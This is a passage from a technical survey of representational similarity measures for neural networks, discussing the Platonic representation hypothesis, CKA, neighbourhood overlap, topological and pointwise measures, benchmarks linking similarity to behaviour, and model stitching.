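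The highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that on average the models agreed on fewer than two neighbours in ten. Two unrelated layers would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance, so the models do have something in common. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

The agreement reported in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also depends on how it was measured. The paper limited unusually large activations and averaged over tokens, and found no strong agreement when it used only the last token. Its first measure, CKA, showed only a "very weak trend" even among models of the same kind. The paper argues that CKA is too strict, because it may not matter exactly how far apart a model places an orange and Bill Gates. That is a reasonable argument for a local measure, but it narrows the hypothesis, since the paper's mathematical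 argument predicts agreement on the whole Gram matrix.

### Calibrating for model size

Larger models could look more alike for two reasons unrelated to what they have learned. They are wider, which raises the null baseline of CKA, and they are deeper, which gives more pairs of layers to search for the highest score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for both. They used the same 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 pairs of language and image models, whose layer widths ranged from about a fifth to eight times the number of inputs.

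Their method extends the permutation test to the highest score over all pairs of layers. They shuffle the captions relative to the images, using the same order for every layer, and record the highest score. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that about 5% of the shuffled maxima exceed. The calibrated score is (T − τ) / (1 − τ), where T is the maximum for the unshuffled data, or 0 if T is below τ. If T is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. If they calibrated each pair of layers first and then took the maximum, choosing the best pair would still inflate the result.

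Width probably matters more than the number of layer pairs compared. Gröger and colleagues show that the highest chance score exceeds the average by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Going from 384 pairs to 1,920 raises this limit by only about 13%. But the two factors also interact, because a search over many layers can pick out those with the highest baselines.

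They then measured how closely each score followed the ability of the language models:

| Measure | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbourhood overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to nearest neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic representation hypothesis, because representations with the same global geometry must have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true. They found the same pattern when comparing language models with video models.

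The correction weakens the case for global convergence without disproving it. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and small and large models could share some global structure even if the trend were flat. The correction does little to weaken Huh and colleagues' main result, which already relied on neighbours, but it matters more for claims based on raw CKA.

Gröger and colleagues used RBF CKA with a small bandwidth to test whether distances to neighbours also match across models, and found no agreement after calibration. This result is weak evidence on its own, because at a very small bandwidth the Gram matrix may contain little except each input's similarity to itself.

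### Is the agreement only local?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once, because neighbourhood overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It finds each representation's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs, and scores two representations by the share of links their trees have in common.

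After the same calibration, all 204 pairs of models agreed more than expected by chance, and agreement generally rose with model size. The new score ranked the pairs in almost the same order as neighbourhood overlap did (correlation 0.97). You et al. conclude that convergence extends to global structure.

But some of the agreement between the two measures is built in, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour. At least half of the tree's links are therefore nearest-neighbour links, and the remaining links would be a better test of global structure.

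You et al. also tested distances more directly. They kept the shared links but reduced each link's weight according to how much its length differed between the two models, after adjusting for overall scale. At a moderate setting, where a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 0.39, the local score fell to 39% of its original value and the global score to 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell to less than 6%.

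Scores were bound to fall somewhat, because distances in separately trained models never match exactly. Larger models also lost their advantage at both scales as the requirement became stricter, a more informative result than the fall itself. That loss may partly reflect noise, because only a few links still count at the strictest settings. The results still support Gröger and colleagues' finding that models agree more on which inputs are related than on how far apart they are.

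Other replies question the step from similar representations to a shared model of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on correlation can't determine what a representation is about when several things could have produced it, as in the earlier example of the switch and the lamp. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' embeddings are aligned but objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. Huh and colleagues do offer a more specific target, the table of pointwise mutual information. But matching that table would require agreement on the strength of every relation, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for shared neighbours.

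## Which relations among data points the scores miss

Models can agree on which inputs are neighbours without agreeing on distances, and CKA can be close to 1 even when two layers disagree about almost every neighbour. Suppose a layer sorts 100 pictures, half of cats and half of ships, into two clusters at −10 and +10 along one axis. Within each cluster, the pictures scatter along two other axes with a variance of 1. A second layer forms the same two clusters, but its scatter is unrelated to the first layer's. The cluster axis has a variance of 100 and matches perfectly, while the other components match nothing:

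CKA = 100² / (100² + 1² + 1²) = 0.9998

In each layer, the nearest neighbour of a cat picture is a random one of the other 49 cat pictures, so the two layers agree on the nearest neighbour of only about 1 picture in 49, or 2%.

One strong direction determines this score, and a classifier would need that direction. The score is good evidence of whether both layers separate cats from ships, but not of whether the same cats are similar to each other in both layers. RSA with a rank correlation is somewhat more sensitive to these finer similarities. It gives about 0.75 because the same half of the distances is larger in both layers, but the order within each half does not match.

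### Neighbourhood overlap

Neighbourhood overlap measures directly what CKA misses in this example. For each input i, we list its k nearest neighbours in each layer, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and average the share that the two lists have in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

If two layers are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one layer has a k / (n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that this is the null baseline for the fraction of neighbours the layers share. Unlike CKA's baseline, it doesn't depend on the width of the layers.

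For the cats and ships, the overlap depends on k in a way that we can calculate:

| k | Expected overlap | Baseline, k / 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 49 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 74 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

With a k of 10, the overlap is twice the baseline, so the layers would probably pass a permutation test, because both separate cats from ships. If we shuffle cats only with cats and ships only with ships, the expected overlap is also 0.20, so the overlap is no evidence that the layers agree on which cats are similar to each other, or which ships. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* notes that clustered inputs need restricted shuffles of this kind.

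The same problem could affect real comparisons. If 1,024 inputs fell into 16 equal topics, two models that agreed only on the topics would have a nearest-neighbor overlap of 10/63, or about 0.16, at k = 10. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports the same figure as its best score between image and language models. Shuffling the inputs within each topic would show how much of the models' agreement goes beyond the topics.

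Overlap also has the opposite weakness to CKA. If the clusters stay well separated, moving a whole cluster doesn't change any point's nearest neighbours. A network that places cats near dogs and one that places cats near ships could therefore have an overlap of 1, while their CKA would be below 1.

Several variants use more information than the number of shared neighbours. Rank similarity, one of the measures in the benchmark *ReSi* (2024), also considers their order. CKNNA compares two Gram matrices as CKA does, but only counts pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both layers. Cycle-kNN checks whether any of an input's neighbours in one layer has that input as a neighbour in the other layer. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* calls this stricter than overlap, but an input counts as a match even if only one of its neighbours meets the condition. With a k of 10, the cats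 and ships would score above 0.8 on cycle-kNN.

### Whether the choice of k decides the result

A plot of overlap against k would be more informative than the overlap at a single k. In the table, the same two layers score anywhere from 0.02 to 1 depending on k, which supports the common objection that a researcher can change the score by changing k. The overlap reaches 1 when k equals the number of other pictures in a cluster, so the plot would show that the layers share the clusters but no finer structure.

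*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) uses the triplet similarity index (TSI), which does not require choosing a neighbourhood size k. TSI is the share of input triplets (a, b, c) in which the same input, b or c, is closer to a in both layers. If there are no ties, TSI is 1 exactly when the neighbourhood overlap is 1 for every k. For unrelated layers it averages ½, whatever the number of inputs or the width of the layers.

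TSI is also hard to distort with outliers. Changing 1% of the inputs can affect only triplets that include a changed input, about 3% of the total, so the score can't move by more than about 0.03. Estimating TSI takes little compute, because 10,000 random triplets give a standard error of at most 0.005 regardless of the dataset's size.

Soares and colleagues argue that a perfect match on triplets severely restricts the geometry, even though the distances themselves are ignored, because the number of triplets grows with the cube of the number of inputs. They cite a proof that, under suitable conditions, the order of the distances determines a representation as the number of inputs grows, apart from rotation, reflection, shifts and overall scale.

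The link between TSI and nearest neighbours is much weaker when TSI is below 1. For the cats and ships, TSI is 0.75 because the layers agree whenever b and c belong to different clusters, which is about half the time, and agree by chance on half of the remaining triplets. Suppose instead that 10,000 inputs form 100 equal, well-separated clusters, and that two layers place the clusters in the same way but scatter the inputs within them independently. Only 1% of triplets have b and c in the same cluster, so TSI is about 0.995, although the layers agree on nearest neighbours within each cluster only by chance. TSI avoids choosing k by averaging over all scales, but most triplets compare distances between clusters. Neighbour overlap at several values of k is better for finding disagreements within clusters.

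### Curved surfaces

Straight-line distances can also mislead when inputs lie along a curve or a curved surface, often called a manifold. Suppose one layer places 100 inputs at equal steps along a straight line, and another bends the line into a ring with a gap three steps wide. Every input keeps the same two nearest neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour overlap at k = 2 is 1. Linear CKA is 0.46, because the two ends are farthest apart on the line but close together on the ring.

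Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, propose a version of CKA that follows the surface instead. Manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA) replaces each Gram matrix with a table built as follows:

1. For each input, keep only its k nearest neighbours and set the rest of its row to 0.
2. Give the nearest neighbour the largest weight, and reduce the weight of the others according to how much farther away they are.
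3. Adjust the rate of this reduction for each input so that every row has the same total.

MKA then centres the rows and compares the two tables by a normalised sum of products, as in CKA. The fixed row totals limit the influence of an isolated input and give crowded and sparse regions equal weight.

Islam and colleagues tested MKA on 1,000 points from a spiral called the Swiss roll and 1,000 from an S-shaped curve. Each is a single line bent within a plane, so a measure that follows the line should give them a high score. RBF CKA with the median distance as its bandwidth gave them a low score, and gave a higher one when the researchers distorted the S until its points no longer formed a line. MKA gave its highest score for the undistorted S-curve and declined as the distortion grew. CKA with a small bandwidth also passed this test, as did kCKA, a simpler version that keeps only the k nearest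 neighbours but does not fix the row totals.

In another experiment, Islam and colleagues found that kCKA ranked a series of shapes correctly only when k was small, while MKA did so for every k they tried. Sensitivity to k therefore depends partly on how a measure treats the neighbours, and weighting them by distance seems to reduce it. Islam and colleagues also repeated Davari and colleagues' test in which one of two neighbouring groups moves away. MKA stayed high as the gap widened, whereas CKA fell even with a smaller bandwidth.

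It is less clear that MKA works better on trained networks. On the *ReSi* benchmark, which tests, for example, whether a measure can distinguish networks trained on different amounts of mislabelled data, MKA had the best average rank for image models. CKA was clearly best for language models, and local measures performed about equally well on networks that process graphs. MKA is therefore useful for questions about the surface the data points lie on, but the synthetic results don't make it the better general choice.

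In a 50-layer residual network for image classification, the bright square in the CKA heatmap was fainter with MKA and disappeared in the later layers. We would expect this if a few images with very large activations cause the square, because MKA gives each image the same total weight.

### Connectedness and holes

Closing the gap in the ring from the last example turns the line into a loop. The points hardly move, and linear CKA between the open and closed rings is 0.999. But the change could matter if, for example, the inputs are views of a rotating object, because only the closed ring places the last view next to the first.

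Topological data analysis studies such properties by linking all pairs of points closer than a threshold and then raising the threshold. As it rises, separate groups join, and loops form around holes and eventually fill in. Features that last over a wide range of thresholds are more likely to reflect the shape of the data than accidents of sampling. By this method, the two rings differ in degree, since the open ring also becomes a loop once the threshold exceeds the width of the gap.

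*Representation Topology Divergence* (2022) introduces RTD, a measure that applies this idea to two layers at once. At each threshold, one graph links the inputs that are close in layer X, and another links those that are close in either X or Y. Suppose two groups of inputs are 5 units apart in X but only 1 unit apart in Y. The combined graph joins them at a threshold of 1, but X alone joins them only at 5, so they contribute an interval of length 4. The divergence is the total length of these intervals. It is 0 for equivalent layers and increases as the layers differ more.

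Klabunde and colleagues describe the usual settings. Researchers first divide the distances in each layer by their 90th percentile, so that the layer's overall scale doesn't affect the result. They then calculate the divergence for ten random subsets of 500 inputs and average the results. Because the divergence depends on the order of X and Y, they also need to combine the results for both orders.

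Islam and colleagues repeated two tests from the original work that show what RTD adds. One starts with 300 points in a single cluster and splits them into more and more clusters arranged around a circle. RTD tracked the number of clusters, but CKA did not. Linear CKA misses the change because, with three or more evenly spaced clusters that each have equal variance in both directions, the points as a whole have the same variance in every direction. If the circle has a radius of 10 and each cluster has unit variance in both directions, the calculated linear CKA with the original cluster is about 0.02 whether there are three clusters or twelve.

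The other test merges five concentric rings, one at a time, until one remains. RTD again followed the changes closely, but CKA did not. If the rings are evenly spaced and every point keeps its angle, linear CKA between the five rings and the single one is still 0.89, so losing four rings barely lowers the score.

There is less evidence from trained networks. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes experiments on two image classifiers in which the RTD between a layer and its final state fell during training. SVCCA also shows this convergence, so the result is more a basic check of RTD than a reason to prefer it.

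RTD also failed some of Islam and colleagues' tests. It showed no clear trend on the Swiss roll and the S-curve, and measured less and less similarity to the original arrangement as two groups of points moved apart, much as CKA does. Islam and colleagues suggest that combining all thresholds can blur local structure. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* adds that RTD has no upper limit and depends on the number of inputs, so a value of 3 means little without a comparison. The paper proposes a normalised topological score to fix this.

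Neuroscientists can instead add topology to RSA, using a method from *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2023). They rank the distances in each dissimilarity table and choose two thresholds. Distances below the lower threshold become 0, those above the upper one become 1, and those in between are rescaled. The table records little except which data points are near each other when the thresholds are close together, but is almost the same as the ordinary table when they are far apart.

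Lin and Kriegeskorte also propose replacing each distance with the length of the shortest path through links shorter than the upper threshold. This makes small gaps much easier to detect. With a threshold of two steps, the only path between the ends of the open ring runs through the whole ring, while in the closed ring the same points are one step apart. But with a threshold of four steps, a link spans the gap and most of the difference disappears, so the result depends on the threshold, a choice much like that of k.

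One example of the method uses 40 points arranged in a figure of eight. Pulling the lines slightly apart at the crossing merges the two holes into one. Folding the figure changes most distances but keeps both holes. Tables of ordinary distances mainly distinguished flat figures from folded ones. Tables of shortest-path distances were much more sensitive to whether the lines crossed.

All these methods measure the shape formed by the inputs. They do not directly measure how the units are organised, which depends on which units respond to similar inputs. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* added a term to the training objective that clustered the units in networks trained on handwritten digits. RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores did not change significantly, although the networks differed in which parts of the images they relied on.

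### Whether local measures are too noisy

Averaging over many inputs removes most of the noise in neighbourhood-based scores. The score for a single input is often mostly noise, because each neighbourhood contains few inputs. With 1,024 inputs and a k of 10, unrelated layers usually share no neighbours for a given input and occasionally share one. Averaged over all the inputs, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.010, with a standard deviation of about 0.001.

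Near-ties in distance are a more serious problem. If 4,096 units respond independently at random, the distances from one input to all the others have a standard deviation of only about 1% of their average, so a slight change in the activations can replace most of an input's nearest neighbours. Trained layers usually vary in fewer effective directions, which makes their neighbours more stable. Researchers can test this stability by adding a little noise to a layer's activations, or slightly altering the inputs, and measuring how many neighbours stay the same. If few do, a low neighbour overlap with another network is not evidence of a real difference.

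Lin and Kriegeskorte tested how much local information helps to identify a representation. They used brain scans from 24 people who had viewed 62 images. They tried to tell which of eight visual regions a person's dissimilarity table came from by comparing it with the other people's tables. Tables that emphasised topology identified the region about as well as those that emphasised geometry (p = 0.43). Tables that distinguished only the very closest pairs did significantly worse than either.

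The results were similar for ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier. With little or no added noise, geometry and topology identified layers equally well, but with more noise, geometry worked better. Purely local tables could again be significantly worse. So the objection is partly right, because a measure that uses only the closest neighbours discards information that helps to tell layers and regions apart.

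The same experiments give some support to ignoring the largest distances. Compressing roughly the lowest and highest thirds of the distances in the brain scans did not reduce accuracy. Lin and Kriegeskorte suggest that the largest distances may differ between individuals for no functional reason, because a space with many dimensions has far more ways to keep two unrelated inputs apart than to place two related inputs close together.

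Global and local measures sometimes agree. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that averaging a language model's token representations gave better alignment than individual tokens did, both with debiased CKA, a global measure, and with overlap among the 10 nearest neighbours, a local one. When both kinds of measure support a conclusion, the choice between them matters less.

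### Which inputs cause a disagreement

An average of 0.9 could mean that two layers differ slightly on every input or greatly on a few. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, give each input its own score, called pointwise normalised kernel alignment (PNKA). It compares the input's rows in the two centred Gram matrices, K and L, by the cosine of the angle between them:

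PNKA(i) = Kᵢ · Lᵢ / (‖Kᵢ‖ ‖Lᵢ‖)

An input gets a high score if its dot products with all the inputs follow the same pattern in both layers. Like linear CKA, the measure is unaffected by rotation and overall scale.

Kolling and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization, and compared their last hidden layers on 10,000 test images. CKA for layers like these is typically above 0.9, but about 710 images had a PNKA below 0.85. The two networks' predictions disagreed most on these images, and the networks misclassified many of them. A researcher can therefore look at the images that make two networks differ, instead of reporting that the networks are 90% similar.

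Researchers can also use the scores to check whether an intervention worked as intended. Kolling and colleagues used PNKA to examine methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. If such a method works as designed, the words it targets should change more than others. For some methods, the targeted words did not change more.

Each row that PNKA compares covers all the inputs, and large dot products count most, so PNKA is not a local measure despite its name. In the example of the cats and ships, every picture has a PNKA above 0.99 because each row mainly reflects which pictures are cats and which are ships. Kolling and colleagues found that images with higher PNKA shared more neighbours in their classifiers, but the example shows that high PNKA doesn't guarantee shared neighbours. Listing the neighbourhood overlap for each input would reveal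 the disagreement, though these individual values would be noisy when k is small.

An input can also have a low PNKA score because a different input moved. If one input moves far enough from the rest, its dot products become the largest entries in every input's row, and the scores of inputs that haven't moved fall too. It is therefore worth removing extreme inputs and recalculating the scores before interpreting them.

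### Which groups of inputs differ

Concept-level methods group inputs to try to find what they have in common, which a list of 710 images doesn't show. A common approach breaks each network's activations into recurring patterns, or concepts, and shows the images that activate each one most strongly. One way to do this is with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to describe activations with a few patterns at a time.

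Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, show how this approach can miss a difference. They trained a small network to recognise the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8, and compared an early version (94% accuracy) with the final one (98%). A standard method for extracting concepts produced nearly the same sets of images for both versions. These sets showed the strongest examples of each digit, which were easy for both networks. They left out the ambiguous digits on which the networks differed, because those activated the concepts less strongly. A sparse autoencoder and a simple clustering method also failed to explain the difference.

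Their own method, RDX, looks for groups of inputs that are close together in network A but not in network B. It replaces each distance with a rank, so that an input's nearest neighbour is at distance 1, the next at 2, and so on. For each pair of inputs, it then calculates

G = tanh(γ (d_A − d_B) / min(d_A, d_B))

Here d_A and d_B are the two ranks, γ is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Dividing by the smaller rank makes changes among close neighbours count more. If a pair goes from rank 500 in A to rank 600 in B, the fraction is −100/500, or −0.2. If it goes from rank 1 to rank 101, the fraction is −100, although the ranks differ by the same amount. A negative value means the pair is closer in A.

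RDX then turns these values into a table in which a large entry means a pair is much closer in A than in B. A clustering algorithm divides the inputs into groups whose pairs have large entries, and RDX shows a small set of neighbouring images from each group. Swapping the networks gives the groups that are close together only in B. In the digit experiment, RDX produced groups of images that the early network placed close together and the final network separated.

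Two networks, A and B, may arrange their inputs differently only because one has stretched some directions. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest, before applying RDX, optionally transforming A's representation with the linear map that gives it the highest CKA with B's. Any groups RDX still finds reflect differences that the fitted map could not remove.

The RDX paper evaluates the method by counting how often a pair of images in a displayed group is closer in A than in B. This is close to what RDX searches for, so a high success rate shows that the algorithm works but not that a group corresponds to a meaningful concept. The paper's experiments on networks with known differences are better evidence, because the researchers had created those differences and could check whether the groups matched them.

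RDX would also find groups in the cats and ships example, since some cats are bound to be closer together in one layer than in the other by chance. One control is to compare two networks that differ only in their random initialization and see whether the groups are as large and as easy to describe. Another is to find the groups using half of the images and check whether similar images in the other half show the same difference.

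Some other methods extract concepts from each network separately and then pair them, which can leave partly overlapping concepts that are hard to compare. Universal sparse autoencoders learn one set of concepts for several networks, but they need new training for each new network or dataset. RDX uses both networks from the start and needs no training apart from the optional alignment.

*Representational Difference Distillation* (2026) uses the ranks and differences from RDX to train a small model to imitate a large one. During training, the method periodically recalculates which inputs the two models arrange differently and gives those inputs more weight. A single CKA score couldn't guide training this way because it doesn't identify those inputs.

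## Whether similar scores go with similar behaviour

Similarity scores describe patterns of activity, but researchers often use them to draw conclusions about behaviour, such as whether two networks solve the same tasks or make the same mistakes. Klabunde and colleagues warn against expecting representational and behavioural similarity scores to correlate in general. CKA has one mathematical link to behaviour, through the information that later layers could extract from a representation.

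### CKA as average agreement between readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that linear CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two layers agree, averaged over many tasks. A task gives each of the n inputs a target value, and z is the list of targets. A readout is a weighted sum of a layer's units. For layer X, we choose the weights w that maximise

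(1/n) z · Xw − (b/2) ‖w‖²

The first term rewards readouts that follow the targets, and the second penalises large weights, with b setting the strength of the penalty. The best weights are Xᵀz / (nb), so the readout's values are XXᵀz / (nb), where XXᵀ is the Gram matrix. The same steps for a layer Y give YYᵀz / (nb).

We compare the two readouts by taking their dot product. Suppose that, across the tasks, every target has a variance of 1 and the targets of different inputs are uncorrelated. Then the average dot product is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the entrywise products of the two Gram matrices, which is the numerator of CKA. Dividing it by the geometric mean of the two averages obtained by pairing each layer with itself gives the CKA score.

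The square and the rectangle from the earlier sections illustrate this. Four tasks with targets of +1 and −1 are enough to meet the condition on the targets. The table leaves out the constant 1/(nb).

| Task | Square's readout | Rectangle's readout | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate a, b from c, d | ±4 | ±36 | 576 |
| Separate a, c from b, d | ±4 | ±4 | 64 |
| Separate a, d from b, c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
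| Give all four the same value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dot products average 160, the same numerator as in our first CKA calculation for this pair, so the score is again 0.78. Yet the two layers do equally well on every task, since both separate the inputs perfectly in the first two and neither can do the other two. The score is below 1 only because the rectangle's readout is nine times as strong as the square's in one task and equally strong in another. CKA therefore measures whether readouts agree in relative strength as well as in what they distinguish, so layers with equal accuracy can still score below 1.

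The result also depends on an unusual set of tasks, in which the targets of different inputs are uncorrelated. In such tasks, knowing the target for one picture of a cat doesn't help predict the target for another, whereas real tasks usually give similar inputs similar targets. Harvey and colleagues show how to allow for correlated targets, but the average is then no longer ordinary CKA.

If we penalise the size of the readout's output instead of the size of its weights, the same derivation gives the mean squared canonical correlation. CKA is therefore the better fit if we think a later layer can't easily use a feature that needs large weights, while CCA fits better if we think any linearly available feature should count fully, regardless of the size of the weights it needs.

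An average over tasks can also hide a complete failure on one of them. The altered rectangle has lost the square's second feature, so it can't separate a and c from b and d, but its CKA with the square is still 0.70. Similarly, Cloos and colleagues tuned noise to match one set of brain recordings, and a decoder recovered less task information from the noise than from the recordings, even though the CKA between them was close to 1.

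Harvey and colleagues found that the Procrustes distance is stricter. A small distance guarantees that the two layers' readouts differ little on average, but the reverse holds only when the two Gram matrices differ in few directions. Suppose two layers have nothing in common, each varies equally in 50 directions, and we scale each layer's total variance to 1. Their Procrustes distance is 1.41, the largest possible, but the typical difference between their readouts is only 0.2, because each readout is weak. Consistent with this, Cloos and colleagues found that, in practice, data with a high Procrustes similarity also had a high CKA.

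The theorem covers linear regression on a fixed set of inputs. It doesn't cover classifiers, nonlinear readouts or new inputs. It describes what a later layer could read out, regardless of what the network's later layers actually do.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding and colleagues tested similarity measures against changes in performance. They judged each measure on sensitivity (whether it responds to changes that affect behaviour) and specificity (whether it ignores changes that don't).

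A test of specificity compared copies of the language model BERT trained the same way from different random starts. A good measure should rate the same layer in two copies as more alike than distant layers within one copy. PWCCA failed because it rated the seventh layers of two copies as less alike than either was to any other layer in its own network. CKA could distinguish the other copy's seventh layer from layers three steps away, and Procrustes could distinguish it from layers four or five steps away. PWCCA had done well in the layer-matching test on Transformers, but that test compared layers only between networks, so it couldn't reveal this problem.

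Ding and colleagues ran the sensitivity test on BERT's last layer, which has 768 units. They deleted the layer's principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear classifier, or probe, on what was left to predict whether film reviews were positive. The probe was 80% accurate with the full layer, and guessing would give 50%. They counted a measure as detecting the damage once it scored the damaged layer as less similar to the original than the same layer in another copy of BERT was.

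| Measure | Components deleted before it noticed | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

We can see why from the principal-component form of CKA. If a damaged copy keeps only the k largest components, its CKA with the original is

√((λ₁² + … + λₖ²) / (λ₁² + … + λₚ²))

where p is the number of components in the original. The Procrustes cosine has the same form but without the squares on the eigenvalues. Suppose the eigenvalues of a 768-unit layer fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. If we keep 23 components, or 3%, the Procrustes cosine drops to 0.72, while CKA is still 0.99. The copy has lost almost half of its variance, along with every task that depended on the missing directions.

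Ding and colleagues then combined both ideas in a single test. They took the best-performing representation in a collection as a reference, measured how far every other representation was from it, and correlated these distances with the differences in performance. The table gives the rank correlations. They could not calculate PWCCA for the image networks because these had more activations than there were images.

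| What varied | Performance measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer, BERT | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Random start and layer, BERT | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Random start and deleted components, BERT | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start of fine-tuning, BERT | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
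| Random starts of both training stages, BERT | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Random starts of both training stages, BERT | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Random start and layer, image networks | Probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Random start, image networks | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

CKA performed best when the layer varied, and PWCCA performed best when components were missing. Procrustes was always close to the best, so Ding and colleagues recommend it as the most consistent of the three. However, the averages over the language tests are close, at 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA.

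The highest correlations, in the first two rows, are also the easiest to achieve, because probe accuracy in BERT depends strongly on depth and any measure that rates distant layers as less similar will do well. Comparing two separately trained models at the same depth is more like the tests in which only the random start varied, where the correlations were much lower.

The results are more encouraging for misleading sentence pairs, which share many words and so can lead a model to wrongly label one sentence as following from the other. The 100 fine-tuned models performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly predicted these differences, even though Ding and colleagues calculated the scores on ordinary sentences. Some of the measures' sensitivity to random starts therefore reflects real differences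 in behaviour, although the specificity test made it look like a fault. None of the measures was much use on antonyms, numerical reasoning and corrupted images, where accuracy probably varied less.

### Larger benchmarks

*ReSi* extends this approach to 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, texts and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests compare networks that differ only in their random start. One correlates similarity scores with differences in accuracy, and the other with differences in individual predictions.

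Three more tests use groups of networks trained differently. In the first, the groups differ in how many training labels are random. In the second, they differ in how far the networks can rely on a planted shortcut that reveals the answer, and in the third, in how much the training data was altered to make the networks robust. A measure passes if it gives higher similarity scores to networks from the same group than to networks from different groups. A further test, the last, checks whether similarity falls as layers within one network get farther apart.

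No measure did best in every case. Across all the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Its results for one network and dataset from each field show how much its performance depends on what is being tested. The results are correlations for the two tests of predictions and the layer test. For the other tests, they are scores for how well the measure separates the groups, where 1 is perfect.

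| Test of linear CKA | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Language (BERT) | Images (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in accuracy | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Differences in predictions | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Random labels | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Altered training data | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Distance between layers | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

CKA always identified which layers were close together, but its scores correlated only weakly with differences between two networks' predictions. The other measures weren't much better. The highest correlations were 0.63 for the graph network, 0.56 for BERT and 0.45 for the image network, each from a different measure or group of measures. The shortcut test comes closest to measuring whether two models use the same features. On that test, measures based on nearest neighbours reached 0.64 in BERT, compared with 0.38 for CKA.

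These results come only from the last hidden layer, where representations are closest to the predictions, so the link with behaviour may be weaker in earlier layers. The groups in *ReSi* may also differ less internally than their training suggests. *ReSi* recommends choosing a measure to suit the question. It suggests CKA or a related measure, distance correlation, for language models, and a version of neighbourhood overlap for image models.

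Other studies test whether a measure can separate families of models. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared 35 image models from six families, which differed in design and in whether they had learned from labels. They didn't test CKA. For each measure, they subtracted the average score between families from the average score within families, then divided by the typical spread of the scores. RSA separated the families best, at 3.95, followed by soft matching at 3.59, Procrustes at 3.03 and linear regression at 2.02.

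Wu and colleagues conclude that measures discriminate better when they allow less freedom in lining up two layers. This is consistent with the results for the three measures that fit a map between layers. It doesn't explain why RSA discriminated so much better than Procrustes, since both were invariant to rotation in this study. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* found that a combination of several measures recovered model families, and the organisation of the human visual cortex, better than any single measure did.

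A measure can recognise which family a model belongs to without tracking how the model behaves. Two image models of different designs can give nearly the same answers, and a measure that clearly separates such models is responding to something other than their behaviour. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families sometimes converge, in which case their test would penalise a measure for correctly rating them as similar.

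### How model stitching works

Model stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a general method of comparison. One network, the sender, supplies the early layers, and the other, the receiver, supplies the late ones:

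1. Train both networks and freeze their weights.
2. Run each input through the sender up to the chosen layer.
3. Pass the activations through a stitch, a simple trainable map that turns them into activations for the receiver's layer.
4. Run the result through the rest of the receiver to get an answer.
5. Train only the stitch, so that the answers are as accurate as possible.
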